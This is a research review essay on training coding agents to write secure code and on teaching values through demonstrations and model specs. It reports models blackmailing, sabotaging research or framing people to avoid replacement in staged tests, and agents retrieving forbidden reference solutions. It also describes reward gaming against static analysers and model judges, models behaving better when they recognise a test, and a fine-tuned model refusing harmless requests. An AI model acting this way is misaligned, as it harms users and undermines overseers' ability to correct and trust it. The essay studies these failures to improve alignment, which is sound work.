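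None of this proves that planning or testing makes code secure. Some tasks may have obvious risks, which would make both the right plan and the right safeguard more likely. The highest correlation also comes close to comparing the outcome with itself, because having a safeguard against the tested flaw is nearly the same as passing the security test. The negative figure for testing may only mean that the agent tests more when a task is hard. GPT-5.6 Sol also labelled its own work, although it judged relevance without seeing the final results. To find out whether the habits matter, the researchers had to train agents in them.

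### Four tasks, a graded reward and a hint

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B on demonstrations from a larger model, MiniMax M2.7. They built tasks from 240 features, had MiniMax M2.7 attempt each task 20 times, and kept only the attempts that passed a check.

| Task | What MiniMax M2.7 received | Which attempts became demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Coding with a reminder | A feature request and general security advice | Those that passed the functional and security tests |
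| Coding with the risk named | The request and the weakness class or known vulnerability | Those that passed the functional and security tests |
| Planning | The request and a list of possible weakness classes | Those that picked the right class |
| Test writing | The right weakness class | Those whose test ran and told the vulnerable version from the secure one |

For the 16-byte buffer, a planning demonstration would identify an out-of-bounds write. A test-writing demonstration would send 16 bytes and check the memory after the buffer. Both show work that isn't visible in a finished program.

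Some versions of the student then practised with RL. Each attempt received the reward

The reward R is 1 if the code works and is secure, 0.5 if it works but is vulnerable, and −0.5 if it doesn't work.

Under this reward, a secure program that does nothing useful scores worse than a vulnerable one that works. When no attempt at a task is secure, the model learns nothing if all the attempts score the same, and if only one works, training makes that vulnerable program more likely.

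The hint-guided version gives the student guidance throughout its attempt, even if every attempt fails the security tests. GPT-5.6 Sol is given a task's security tests and writes a hint about the task. The student attempts the task without the hint. A teacher that is given the hint then assigns its own probabilities to each token in the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's while still applying the reward.

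The researchers tried four levels of hint. The first named the weakness class, the second added the property that must hold, the third suggested how to check it, and the fourth gave concrete inputs and the correct response. Naming the class barely helped, which agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found on SusVibes. The fourth level helped much more, so they used it for training. They conclude that the hard part is working out how a known type of flaw threatens the specific code at hand.

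### What secure solutions alone taught

The researchers tested the models on 100 features from real projects (PatchEval-Gen) and 420 web backends from an automatically generated set (AutoBaxBench). They also trained a copy on a plain mixture of examples about as large as the full set of four tasks. The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations for the functional-and-secure rate.

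| Training | PatchEval-Gen, functional | PatchEval-Gen, functional and secure | AutoBaxBench, functional | AutoBaxBench, functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 13.3% ± 1.5 | 33.7% | 18.5% ± 1.0 |
| Secure solutions only | 62.0% | 9.3% ± 1.5 | 48.1% | 27.9% ± 2.2 |
| Secure solutions, then RL | 64.0% | 12.7% ± 2.5 | 48.3% | 28.3% ± 1.2 |
| Plain mixture | 54.7% | 10.0% ± 3.0 | 43.4% | 24.1% ± 1.9 |
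| Four tasks | 62.0% | 12.7% ± 1.2 | 47.7% | 32.2% ± 2.0 |
| Four tasks, then RL | 60.7% | 14.0% ± 1.0 | 51.0% | 33.9% ± 0.7 |
| Four tasks, then hints | 60.0% | 15.3% ± 0.6 | 46.8% | 32.9% ± 0.5 |

After training on secure solutions, the agent wrote working code for more PatchEval-Gen tasks but secure code for fewer. The researchers conclude that the agent "only learns how to mimic the functionality implementation behaviors". The figures fit that conclusion, although the drop in secure code is four tasks in 100. The standard deviations measure how much repeated runs on the same tasks differ, so a different set of 100 tasks could still give a different result.

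On AutoBaxBench, the same demonstrations raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 18.5 to 27.9 percent, which contradicts the claim as stated. But most of the increase came from the model writing more working programs. Working programs were only slightly more likely to be secure, at 58 percent after training on secure solutions compared with about 55 percent before. Had that figure stayed at 55 percent, the overall share would still have risen to about 26 percent.

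Training on the four tasks helped more on AutoBaxBench, where 68 percent of the model's working programs were secure, compared with 55 percent after training on the plain mixture. The two training sets were similar in size, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the difference. But on PatchEval-Gen, training on the four tasks only brought the model back to about where it started.

The rows for RL and hints need more caution because their scores may include improvement on familiar tasks. The researchers report that these models practised on the remaining 100 and 420 tasks, which appear to be the ones in the table. Even with that possible advantage, RL after training on secure solutions alone reached only 28.3 percent on AutoBaxBench, well below what training on the four tasks achieved without RL.

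### Weakness classes absent from training

The researchers also tested the models on SusVibes and BaxBench, which supplied no training tasks. The table counts successes on tasks involving weakness classes that were absent from the training data, though seven of the 78 SusVibes tasks also involve a class that was present.

| Training | SusVibes, functional (of 78) | SusVibes, functional and secure | BaxBench, functional (of 140) | BaxBench, functional and secure |
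|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| Four tasks | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Four tasks, then RL | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| Four tasks, then hints | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

The best result on SusVibes was a rise from six tasks to 15 after training with hints. If that training had no effect, a gain this large would occur by chance about once in 85 trials. On BaxBench, the same model produced 12 more working programs but only four more that were also secure, so the secure share of its working programs stayed at 34 percent. RL did better there, with 10 more secure programs.

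These results suggest that the model learned more from the demonstrations than a list of known fixes. But "unseen" means only that the exact catalogue number was missing from the training data. One of the three BaxBench classes, unsafe file uploads, resembles path traversal, in which a user reaches files outside the permitted directory. The model had trained on path traversal, and the researchers attribute some of its success to this resemblance. The 140 BaxBench tasks also cover only about ten scenarios, because BaxBench combines each scenario with 14 programming frameworks.

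Part of the gain may come from better general coding skill. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software repairs, the untrained model scored 60.9 percent and the trained versions scored 63.4 to 65.0 percent.

Agents may also get help from published repairs. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that agents retrieved the reference solution in 16 percent of 5,174 SusVibes runs, although the prompt prohibited it. Those agents had network access and the project's history. SecureVibe also reports that agents searched for the original repairs and that this was forbidden during testing. If the ban was only an instruction, some of the SusVibes scores may include retrieved answers.

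None of SecureVibe's four benchmarks contains C or C++, so the results provide little evidence about memory safety. Still, an agent that learned to look for a specific threat should do better there too.

### Demonstrations of finding the flaw

In *SecPI*, Wang, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler version of the idea with SFT alone. They gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 1,327 ordinary Python problems and asked it to list the weakness classes that might apply, write working code, and then check the code against the list. They removed these instructions and trained other models on the original problems together with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and code. A model trained this way has to start the security analysis without being asked.

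Training raised the rate at which QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, wrote code that was both functional and secure. The rate rose from 48.2 to 62.2 percent on CWEval, a set of short coding tasks with functional and security tests, and from 18.4 to 22.0 percent on BaxBench, after separate training in that benchmark's format. Without the training, QwQ reached 60.7 percent on CWEval when it received the full instructions, so the training mainly made the model do by default what it could already do on request.

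The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1 generate another set of reasoning from a prompt that named the correct weakness class. Naming the class was the most effective prompt for the untrained model, but training on the resulting reasoning taught the model much less. These demonstrations started from a known weakness, so they never showed how to find one. This supports SecureVibe's case for training on planning as well as on secure code.

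QwQ's score still rose to 56.8 percent when it trained on security reasoning it had written itself rather than reasoning from a stronger model. The score reached 55.8 percent after training on practical problems with no obvious security risk, but fell to 45.9 percent after training on competition puzzles. The researchers suggest that practical code gives a model something real to analyse, while security reasoning about a self-contained puzzle is often invented.

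*SecPI* also includes a small test on memory safety. Training QwQ only on injection flaws made its code more secure on memory-safety tasks, and training it on memory flaws helped with injection. The two kinds of flaw have little in common on the surface, so this is good evidence for a transferable habit. The size of the gain is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. The reported share of all programs that both work and are secure is higher than the share of working programs that are secure, which is impossible.

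After training, every one of QwQ's reasoning texts on CWEval contained a general security word, up from 45.5 percent. Only 51.8 percent contained a term associated with the relevant weakness class, up from 14.5 percent. Keyword counts are crude because a model may avoid a flaw without naming it. Still, security vocabulary became more widespread than attention to the right risk. QwQ also became somewhat worse at general programming, with its score on one test falling from 59.4 to 52.6 percent.

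Smaller models can reason more about security with hardly any effect on the code they write. *Decalage* (2026) reports that asking four small models for secure code more than doubled the share of their reasoning that dealt with validation, resources and threats. Analysis of the resulting programs found no clear improvement in security, and the reasoning often mentioned checks that a text search couldn't find in the code. The sets of programs were small, so the analysis could have missed a modest improvement.

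### What the scorer can see

RL can reward security directly, but the result depends on how the scorer measures it. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to recall security rules and apply them in its reasoning. One rule was to use the safe YAML parser, which Kimi-K3 failed to do in the settings import. They then used RL and scored security with a static analyser, which searches code for known warning signs without running it.

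The table shows a 14-billion-parameter model's results on two benchmarks. CodeLMSec relies on another static analyser, while CWEval also runs tests for function and security. SafeCoder is an earlier fine-tuning method that the researchers applied to the same model.

| Training | CodeLMSec, judged secure | CWEval (Python), functional and secure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| Rule learning | 54.7% | 52.0% |
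| Rule learning, then RL | 98.4% | 52.0% |
| SafeCoder | 97.9% | 20.0% |

After RL, the code scored nearly perfectly on the analyser but no better on CWEval. The two tests use different tasks, and CWEval scores move in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 tasks, so the comparison may have missed a small improvement. Even so, the gap between the two results is too large to ignore. SafeCoder is an extreme case. Its model scored almost as well on the analyser, but its functional-and-secure rate fell by more than half, and it refused many harmless requests. Liu and colleagues had a related problem in their own RL. Their models learned that an answer with no code is never insecure, so they gave full reward only to answers that contained code.

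In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) replaced the analyser with a language model trained to detect vulnerabilities. In place of functional tests, their method, SecCoderX, also rewards a program for keeping roughly the length and structure of the model's original answer. A combined score for security and function rose by a relative 10 percent or so, for instance from 32.5 to 35.8 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

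Most of that gain came from a benchmark where another language model judged whether the code worked. On CWEval, which runs the code, the same model improved from 32.9 to 34.3 percent, and CodeLlama-7B got slightly worse. Wu and colleagues argue that the models must already have been able to write secure code, because RL gave them no secure solutions to copy. This agrees with QwQ's improvement on its own reasoning, but the modest gains show that a reward can leave much of that ability unused.

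In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a scorer's assessment of code can diverge from the code's actual security. They had GPT-5.4-mini revise its solutions to CWEval tasks over five rounds, each time with feedback from one of four scorers, and kept CWEval's own tests hidden. The table shows the change in percentage points from the first round to the last.

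| Source of feedback | Programs the scorer calls secure | Functional and secure in hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the code | +16.0 | 0.0 |
| Tests with expected outputs written by a model | +11.8 | −1.7 |
| Static analyser | +5.0 | +6.7 |
| Attacks run on the program, with a check of what happened | +33.3 | +25.2 |

By the end, the language model that read the code approved many more programs, but the number that passed the hidden tests didn't rise. Running attacks on the programs worked much better, because a program can't pass by looking safe. Le and colleagues revised answers in this experiment without training the model, but they also used the attacks as a reward for RL. Models trained that way did better on hidden tests than models trained with a static analyser or a learned judge, even though all of them learned to score well on the check they were trained with.

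Scorers that run code can still be too narrow, because security tests written for a particular repair may reject a different safeguard that works equally well. *AuraForge* therefore generates tests that check whether an attack has an effect, regardless of where the program stops it. A small Qwen model trained with these tests gained 19.7 points in working code and 6.2 points in code that both worked and was secure, compared with 14.9 and 4.4 points when trained with human-written tests. Even with the generated tests, the gain in working code was about three times the gain in code that was also secure.

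### Principles and the project at hand

Security knowledge may also be too general to use in a large project. *PRECEPT* (2026) gives the coding agent Codex a written library of security principles, which the system revises using test results. Between 81.3 and 98.5 percent of Codex's working code was secure on SeCodePLT, a set of smaller tasks, but only 10.5 to 13.5 percent was secure on 184 SusVibes tasks, where no library made a significant difference.

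The researchers explain that a rule such as "keep file paths inside the allowed directory" is enough for many small tasks, but a real project may need a check that depends on its own code. The experiment doesn't show that principles are useless in real projects. Improving on one of the 88 training tasks changed the score by about one point, so the system could hardly distinguish a useful revision from chance. The training and test tasks also came from different projects, so lessons about one project's code could not help with another.

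SecureVibe's most useful hints described a specific attack on a specific feature, and GPT-5.6 Sol could write them because it had seen the security tests. An agent working for a real client has to find such attacks by reading the project, which limits the case for training habits. The gains on unfamiliar SusVibes tasks suggest that training can help agents find them, but even the best version produced secure, working code for only 15 of the 78 tasks.

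## Specifying values through demonstrations

SecureVibe's developers could check a demonstration by attacking the program in it. Developers who want a model to be honest, or to accept being replaced, also train it on demonstrations, usually conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They pick or write these to match a model spec (also called a constitution), a document that states how the model should behave. Each demonstration shows what to do in one situation but not which value the developer had in mind.

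### Many values fit the same examples

Treat a value as a rule v that picks an action for every situation s. A set of demonstrations is a finite list of situations and actions, D = {(s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ)}, and the values that fit the list are

F(D) = { v : v(sᵢ) = aᵢ for every i from 1 to n }.

If m other situations never appear in the list and each offers two possible actions, F(D) contains 2ᵐ rules, or 1,024 for ten such situations. Most of these rules are absurd, and a learner biased towards simple rules will ignore them, but several sensible ones often remain.

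Suppose every demonstration shows a bank's assistant refusing to give one customer's details to another. The developer may have meant "protect people's privacy", but the refusals fit "protect the bank from complaints" equally well. The two values would lead to different answers if a customer asked whether the bank had leaked her data. Similarly, a programmer who learns secure coding only from examples with text buffers can't tell the rule "leave room for the end marker" from the habit "always write `<`".

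### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers met this problem long before they trained language models. In reinforcement learning, a reward function scores each action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from behaviour. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell describe in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero for everything is always one of them, because it makes every action equally good.

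Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), worked out exactly how much remains open for an agent that favours better actions but sometimes picks others. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, λ the amount of randomness in its choices, and γ the weight it gives to the future. Then for any function v whatsoever, the reward

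f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the situation that follows)

produces exactly the observed behaviour. The function v stands for how good it is to be in a situation, counting everything that may come later. Someone who works late every evening may enjoy the work or may be hoping for a promotion, and the evenings alone don't show which.

If the firm abolishes promotions and the person still works late, the first explanation becomes more likely. Cao and colleagues prove more generally that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments is enough to recover the reward, up to a constant that makes no difference. Their result supports using varied demonstrations, but it assumes that the agent pursues its reward competently and in a known way.

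Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption, since people make systematic mistakes. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour π:

p(R) = π.

For every R there is some planner that produces the observed π, so behaviour alone rules out no reward at all. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Define the reversed planner −p as the one that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite. Then

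(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

and the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be a poor player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. Nearly everyone would choose the first explanation, but they do so because of what they already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone.

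These theorems describe the worst case, in which an observer has no idea what people usually want. A pretrained language model has read a great deal about what people want. The theorems still matter for training because they imply that something besides the demonstrations must determine how a model generalizes from them. In practice, the developer often supplies that extra information. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) derives an explicit reward from expert demonstrations and reports that it improves models. The method considers only a small set of features of each response, which narrows the possible rewards before any demonstrations are used.

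### One preference and two reasons

Many developers also train models on preferences, where a person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, point out that a single mark can rest on unrelated or even conflicting reasons.

In one example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer apologises for not speaking the language and asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer, says which two words it doesn't understand and asks for context. The annotator preferred the longer answer and explained in a written comment that the shorter one sounded snarky and dismissive. Someone who saw only the label might conclude that people want detail. A long, condescending answer would fit that conclusion but still have the tone the annotator disliked.

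Bell and colleagues therefore derive principles from annotators' written reasons and from people's general statements about how AI should behave. They need the general statements because everyday preferences seldom involve rare but serious harms. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one derived from preferences alone. But models trained on the two constitutions scored almost the same on benchmarks, so better-founded principles don't automatically produce a measurably better model.

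### Cheese preferences and two sets of documents

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether written reasons can determine which values a model learns from demonstrations that fit more than one set of values. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on a large and varied set of machine-written documents that discuss its spec. The model sees demonstrations only after this stage.

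The researchers wrote two specs that give different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie: a liking for affordable things in one and a liking for American things in the other. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

The two copies generalised differently. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A model trained only on the documents, without the cheese conversations, showed the new value less strongly. The demonstrations therefore strengthened the value, but which value they strengthened depended on the documents the model had been trained on earlier.

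This result partly agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis, because fine-tuning drew on material the model already had. But the cheese conversations also shifted the model's preferences about art and transport, which is more than a change of format. The experiment is deliberately simple, with a small model and documents written to explain these particular preferences. It shows that the same demonstrations can teach different values, but not how often this happens by accident.

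### An email agent that faces replacement

Li and colleagues then applied the method to agentic misalignment, a failure in which an agent takes unethical actions to preserve itself or protect its goals. In the test, the model manages email for a company and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can, for instance, leak confidential data or put an employee in danger.

The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations with one question and one answer, whereas the test involves tools, a long series of messages and a temptation that the model has to discover for itself. To behave well in the test, the model also has to accept being replaced. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence.

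The table shows how often two Qwen models misbehaved.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, the documents made most of the difference. For Qwen3, demonstrations with written reasoning already achieved 40 of the 47 points. On both models, training on documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning still beat training on demonstrations with reasoning. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour and would rather not train on it directly.

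The advantage may shrink with more training. Li and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations to reach the same result, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents. At the upper end of that range, Qwen3 reached a rate near zero with or without the documents, provided the demonstrations included reasoning. The test had become too easy to show any remaining difference, and this comparison used only one training run per condition.

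The scenarios were new to the models, but the test measures self-preservation, which the spec discussed at length. This resembles telling a coding agent the class of weakness in advance, although the agent still has to recognise the situation. A harder test would present a kind of misconduct that the documents never discuss.

### Rules against reasons in a spec

Developers disagree about whether a spec should consist mainly of rules or of explanations. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Anthropic's constitution says that clear rules make a model easier to predict and evaluate but "fail to anticipate every situation", whereas judgement can adapt to new ones. The opposite view is that explanations are too vague to constrain a model in unfamiliar cases, and that more detailed rules would cover more of those cases.

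Li and colleagues compared the two approaches using three specs built on the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second explained the values behind each rule, and the third, which was as long as the second, divided each rule into many subrules. All three used the same amount of training data. Explanations and subrules both reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

They differed more in one kind of faulty reasoning, where a model reinterprets its own safety policy to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened.

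| Spec | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

The difference between subrules and explanations is large for Qwen2.5 and small for Qwen3. Explaining a rule's purpose makes a model less likely to apply the rule in ways that defeat that purpose.

*SIGMA* (October 2026) reused the two longer specs in a different training method, in which models generate responses with the spec in context. Subrules again worked roughly as well as explanations, and a spec reduced to the titles of its principles helped less than either. At least in these tests, the amount of detail seems to matter more than whether it comes as subrules or explanations. A subrule removes from F(D) the values that give the wrong answer in one more type of case, while an explanation can remove values that fail in cases nobody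 has listed. Only a test on cases well outside those the subrules cover would show whether explanations have this advantage in practice.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic studied the same failure in its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies, including Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem largely to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so the data fit the rule "never threaten anyone" and the narrower rule "never threaten anyone in a chat" equally well.

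The researchers tried demonstrating good conduct in the missing situations. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the test, each offering an assistant an unethical way to reach its goal, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically. This reduced the model's average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent across three staged scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

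They then produced better demonstrations of the same conduct by giving Claude extra instructions to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act transparently and respect established rules. They deleted those instructions before training, much as *SecPI* did with its security instructions. The assistant still declined every time, but it discussed its ethical obligations at greater length. In one example, it reasons that altering performance data would falsify records, and decides to document its objection and raise it through proper channels.

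| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar scenarios | about 30 million | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers saw similar results with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the effect didn't depend on the size of the sets. They conclude that a model learns more from admirable reasons than from right actions alone. The comparison supports this but doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons, because the plain demonstrations contained some reasons too, and the extra instructions also encouraged deference to people and openness about disagreement. The model may have learned those attitudes along with the habit of explaining itself.

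### Three million tokens of advice

The last row of the table is the most surprising. In those conversations, a user faces a dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The assistant only gives advice and faces no such temptation itself.

In one published example, a security architect for a power grid complains that attackers exploit a rule requiring human approval for large automated responses. The rule exists because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. The architect asks what the new threshold should be. Claude declines to choose a number, since the decision should involve people who know the grid and are accountable for it. Claude suggests faster approval procedures and automatic action for small, reversible measures.

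To produce these conversations, the researchers divided Anthropic's constitution into sections. For each section, Claude devised a difficult scenario, then drafted and revised the user's message. Claude was instructed to follow the constitution when it answered that message. Finally, it reviewed the whole conversation alongside the section and rewrote the answer to match the section more closely.

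The last step, the final rewrite of the answers, mattered most. Misconduct was about 1 percent with it and 19 percent without it, which is hardly better than no extra training. Leaving out the revision of the user's message raised the rate only to 2 percent, and that difference could be chance. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did little unless the answers were good. But the final rewrite could change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so this comparison doesn't show which change reduced misconduct.

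The advice data also did better on a broader automated assessment than either set of scenarios modelled on the test. Kutasov and colleagues report that, among released models, training on such scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate on the test close to zero. But in situations far from its training, the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods.

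All these results come from a developer testing its own models in a handful of staged scenarios, and other models did much of the judging. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tried, and that other laboratories may get different results.

### Reciting a constitution and holding it

Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution, written to resemble ordinary texts such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. With a large set of these documents and stories, the blackmail rate of experimental models fell from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories mostly had nothing to do with blackmail.

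A model might memorise such documents without acting on them. To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared how well their experimental models recalled facts about the constitution with how they answered open questions about values and how often they resorted to blackmail. Models with better recall also gave better answers and resorted to blackmail less often. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had partly absorbed the content. However, these models had generally been trained on more documents, which could have improved recall and behaviour separately.

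Two other findings in the same work suggest that what a model can recite may differ from how it behaves. RL improved the models' factual recall without improving their answers to the open questions. The models also answered "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" differently, and this gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training had apparently tied some of the good behaviour to a character that the model didn't always treat as itself.

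OpenAI's results with documents were less encouraging. In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described training three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 fictional accounts of AI systems that choose to behave well, another on accounts of AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then went through RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, without any safety training.

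On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on documents showing good and bad behaviour scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy with no extra documents. On agent tasks, all three had indistinguishable average scores. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about misbehaviour may make the issue more noticeable to a model, whether they show good or bad behaviour.

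These documents explained why the fictional AI had avoided the alternative, so giving a reason is not enough. OpenAI's results might conflict with Anthropic's because OpenAI's documents described choices in particular scenarios rather than the model's own spec, and because no demonstrations of good conduct followed them. Li and colleagues also found documents much less effective without demonstrations. But Anthropic saw some improvement when only general chat data followed the documents, so the order of training can't be the whole explanation.

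### Good behaviour without a lesson in reasons

A later OpenAI study, *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), shows that models can generalise good behaviour without first reading about the reasons for it. The researchers used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare in realistic conversations, which made up a small share of the training. The resulting model did better than a comparable one on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and cheating on tasks.

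When the researchers limited the trait training to health conversations, behaviour also improved in other fields. The model was harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but it still responded to helpful ones. Here the developer specifies good behaviour through scoring instead of documents, but the model could still learn a different value that earns the same scores as the intended one.

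Another option is to give the model principles at the time of use. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive. On principles absent from training, the trained models' responses won 82.5 to 94.7 percent of pairwise comparisons against models that only had the principles in their instructions, and 66.8 to 86.9 percent against models also told to reflect on them. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. This approach separates skill in applying principles from the choice of principles, but somebody still has to write them down.

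### Training one value moves others

Demonstrations of one value can change how a model treats others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), using 66 values taken from Anthropic's constitution, such as being considerate to third parties or avoiding needless questions. They trained copies of four base models on one value at a time, using either demonstrations or pairs of better and worse answers. They could compare the two methods for 49 of the values. They then gave each copy situations in which two values conflict.

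Let a be a model's score on some other value before training and a′ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The effect is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rose, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it fell.

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the remaining gap to 1, so G is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the original 0.6, so G is −0.5. For the value a model was trained on, G averaged between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the base model and method. Effects on other values were smaller on average but sometimes strongly negative. The pattern was similar across models and training methods (average rank correlation 0.76), so it isn't just noise from individual training runs.

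The researchers tried to predict these effects before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted the effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values gave 0.45, and the best possible score for such a method was about 0.89. Similar wording was a poor guide in the physics and mathematics experiments too. An author can't easily tell from reading a spec which of its values will interfere with each other in training.

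Liu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on each of 64 different sets of six values. They then added an answer that violated those values to a conversation and let the user ask for more. Models returned to their values more often when those values were more similar by the same internal measure, with a moderate correlation of 0.43.

These experiments exaggerate ordinary training in one respect. The demonstrations came from a model told to put one value above everything else, whereas developers train many values together and want to balance them. Even so, a demonstration chosen to teach one value evidently carries information about others, whether or not its author intended it to.

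### How far the comparison with secure code goes

In the experiments on both values and secure code, the more useful demonstrations included part of the work that a finished product leaves out. This was planning and test writing for SecureVibe's agents and ethical reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.

However, SecureVibe's developers could check their demonstrations by running the code, whereas no program could confirm that Claude's rewritten advice was better than its first answer. In Le and colleagues' experiment, a language model that judged code by reading it came to approve more programs, even though no more of them were secure. A similar failure would be much harder to notice in ethical advice.

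Model judges also disagree about what a spec requires. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), three models assessed whether answers complied with OpenAI's published spec. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge praised an answer for pushing back on a request, as a conscientious employee would. Another marked the same answer as a violation because the user had only asked the model to transform a text.

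Some of the difficulty lies in the spec itself. Zhang and colleagues found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities across more than 300,000 scenarios that set values against each other. For instance, a principle to assume good intentions conflicts with safety restrictions when someone asks for risky information that may have a legitimate research use. Every task in the secure-coding benchmark had at least one answer that met all the requirements, the repaired program, but a developer can't guarantee that such an answer always exists for a spec of values.

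Some kinds of misconduct, such as sending a blackmail message, are nearly as clear-cut as an overflow. *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* tests models in scenarios involving actions that their own makers' usage policies prohibit. All 16 models took such actions, at rates ranging from 2 percent of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79 percent for Grok 4.3. The result shows that a tester can sometimes observe an action without having to judge an explanation. Because the usage policies are mainly addressed to customers, it doesn't establish that models ignore the specs they trained on.

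Staged scenarios are the closest thing to an attack on a model's values, and like security tests they cover only what somebody thought to try. A model may also recognise a test and behave better because of it, whereas the 16-byte buffer overflows whether or not anyone is testing it. OpenAI says future work on documents about good and bad behaviour should control for this.

For many values, there is no decisive event to watch for. If the power company keeps its threshold, neither an attack nor a quiet year would prove whether Claude's advice was right. Reviewers would have to assess the reasons, which are also the part of the answer that a model can most easily learn to imitate.
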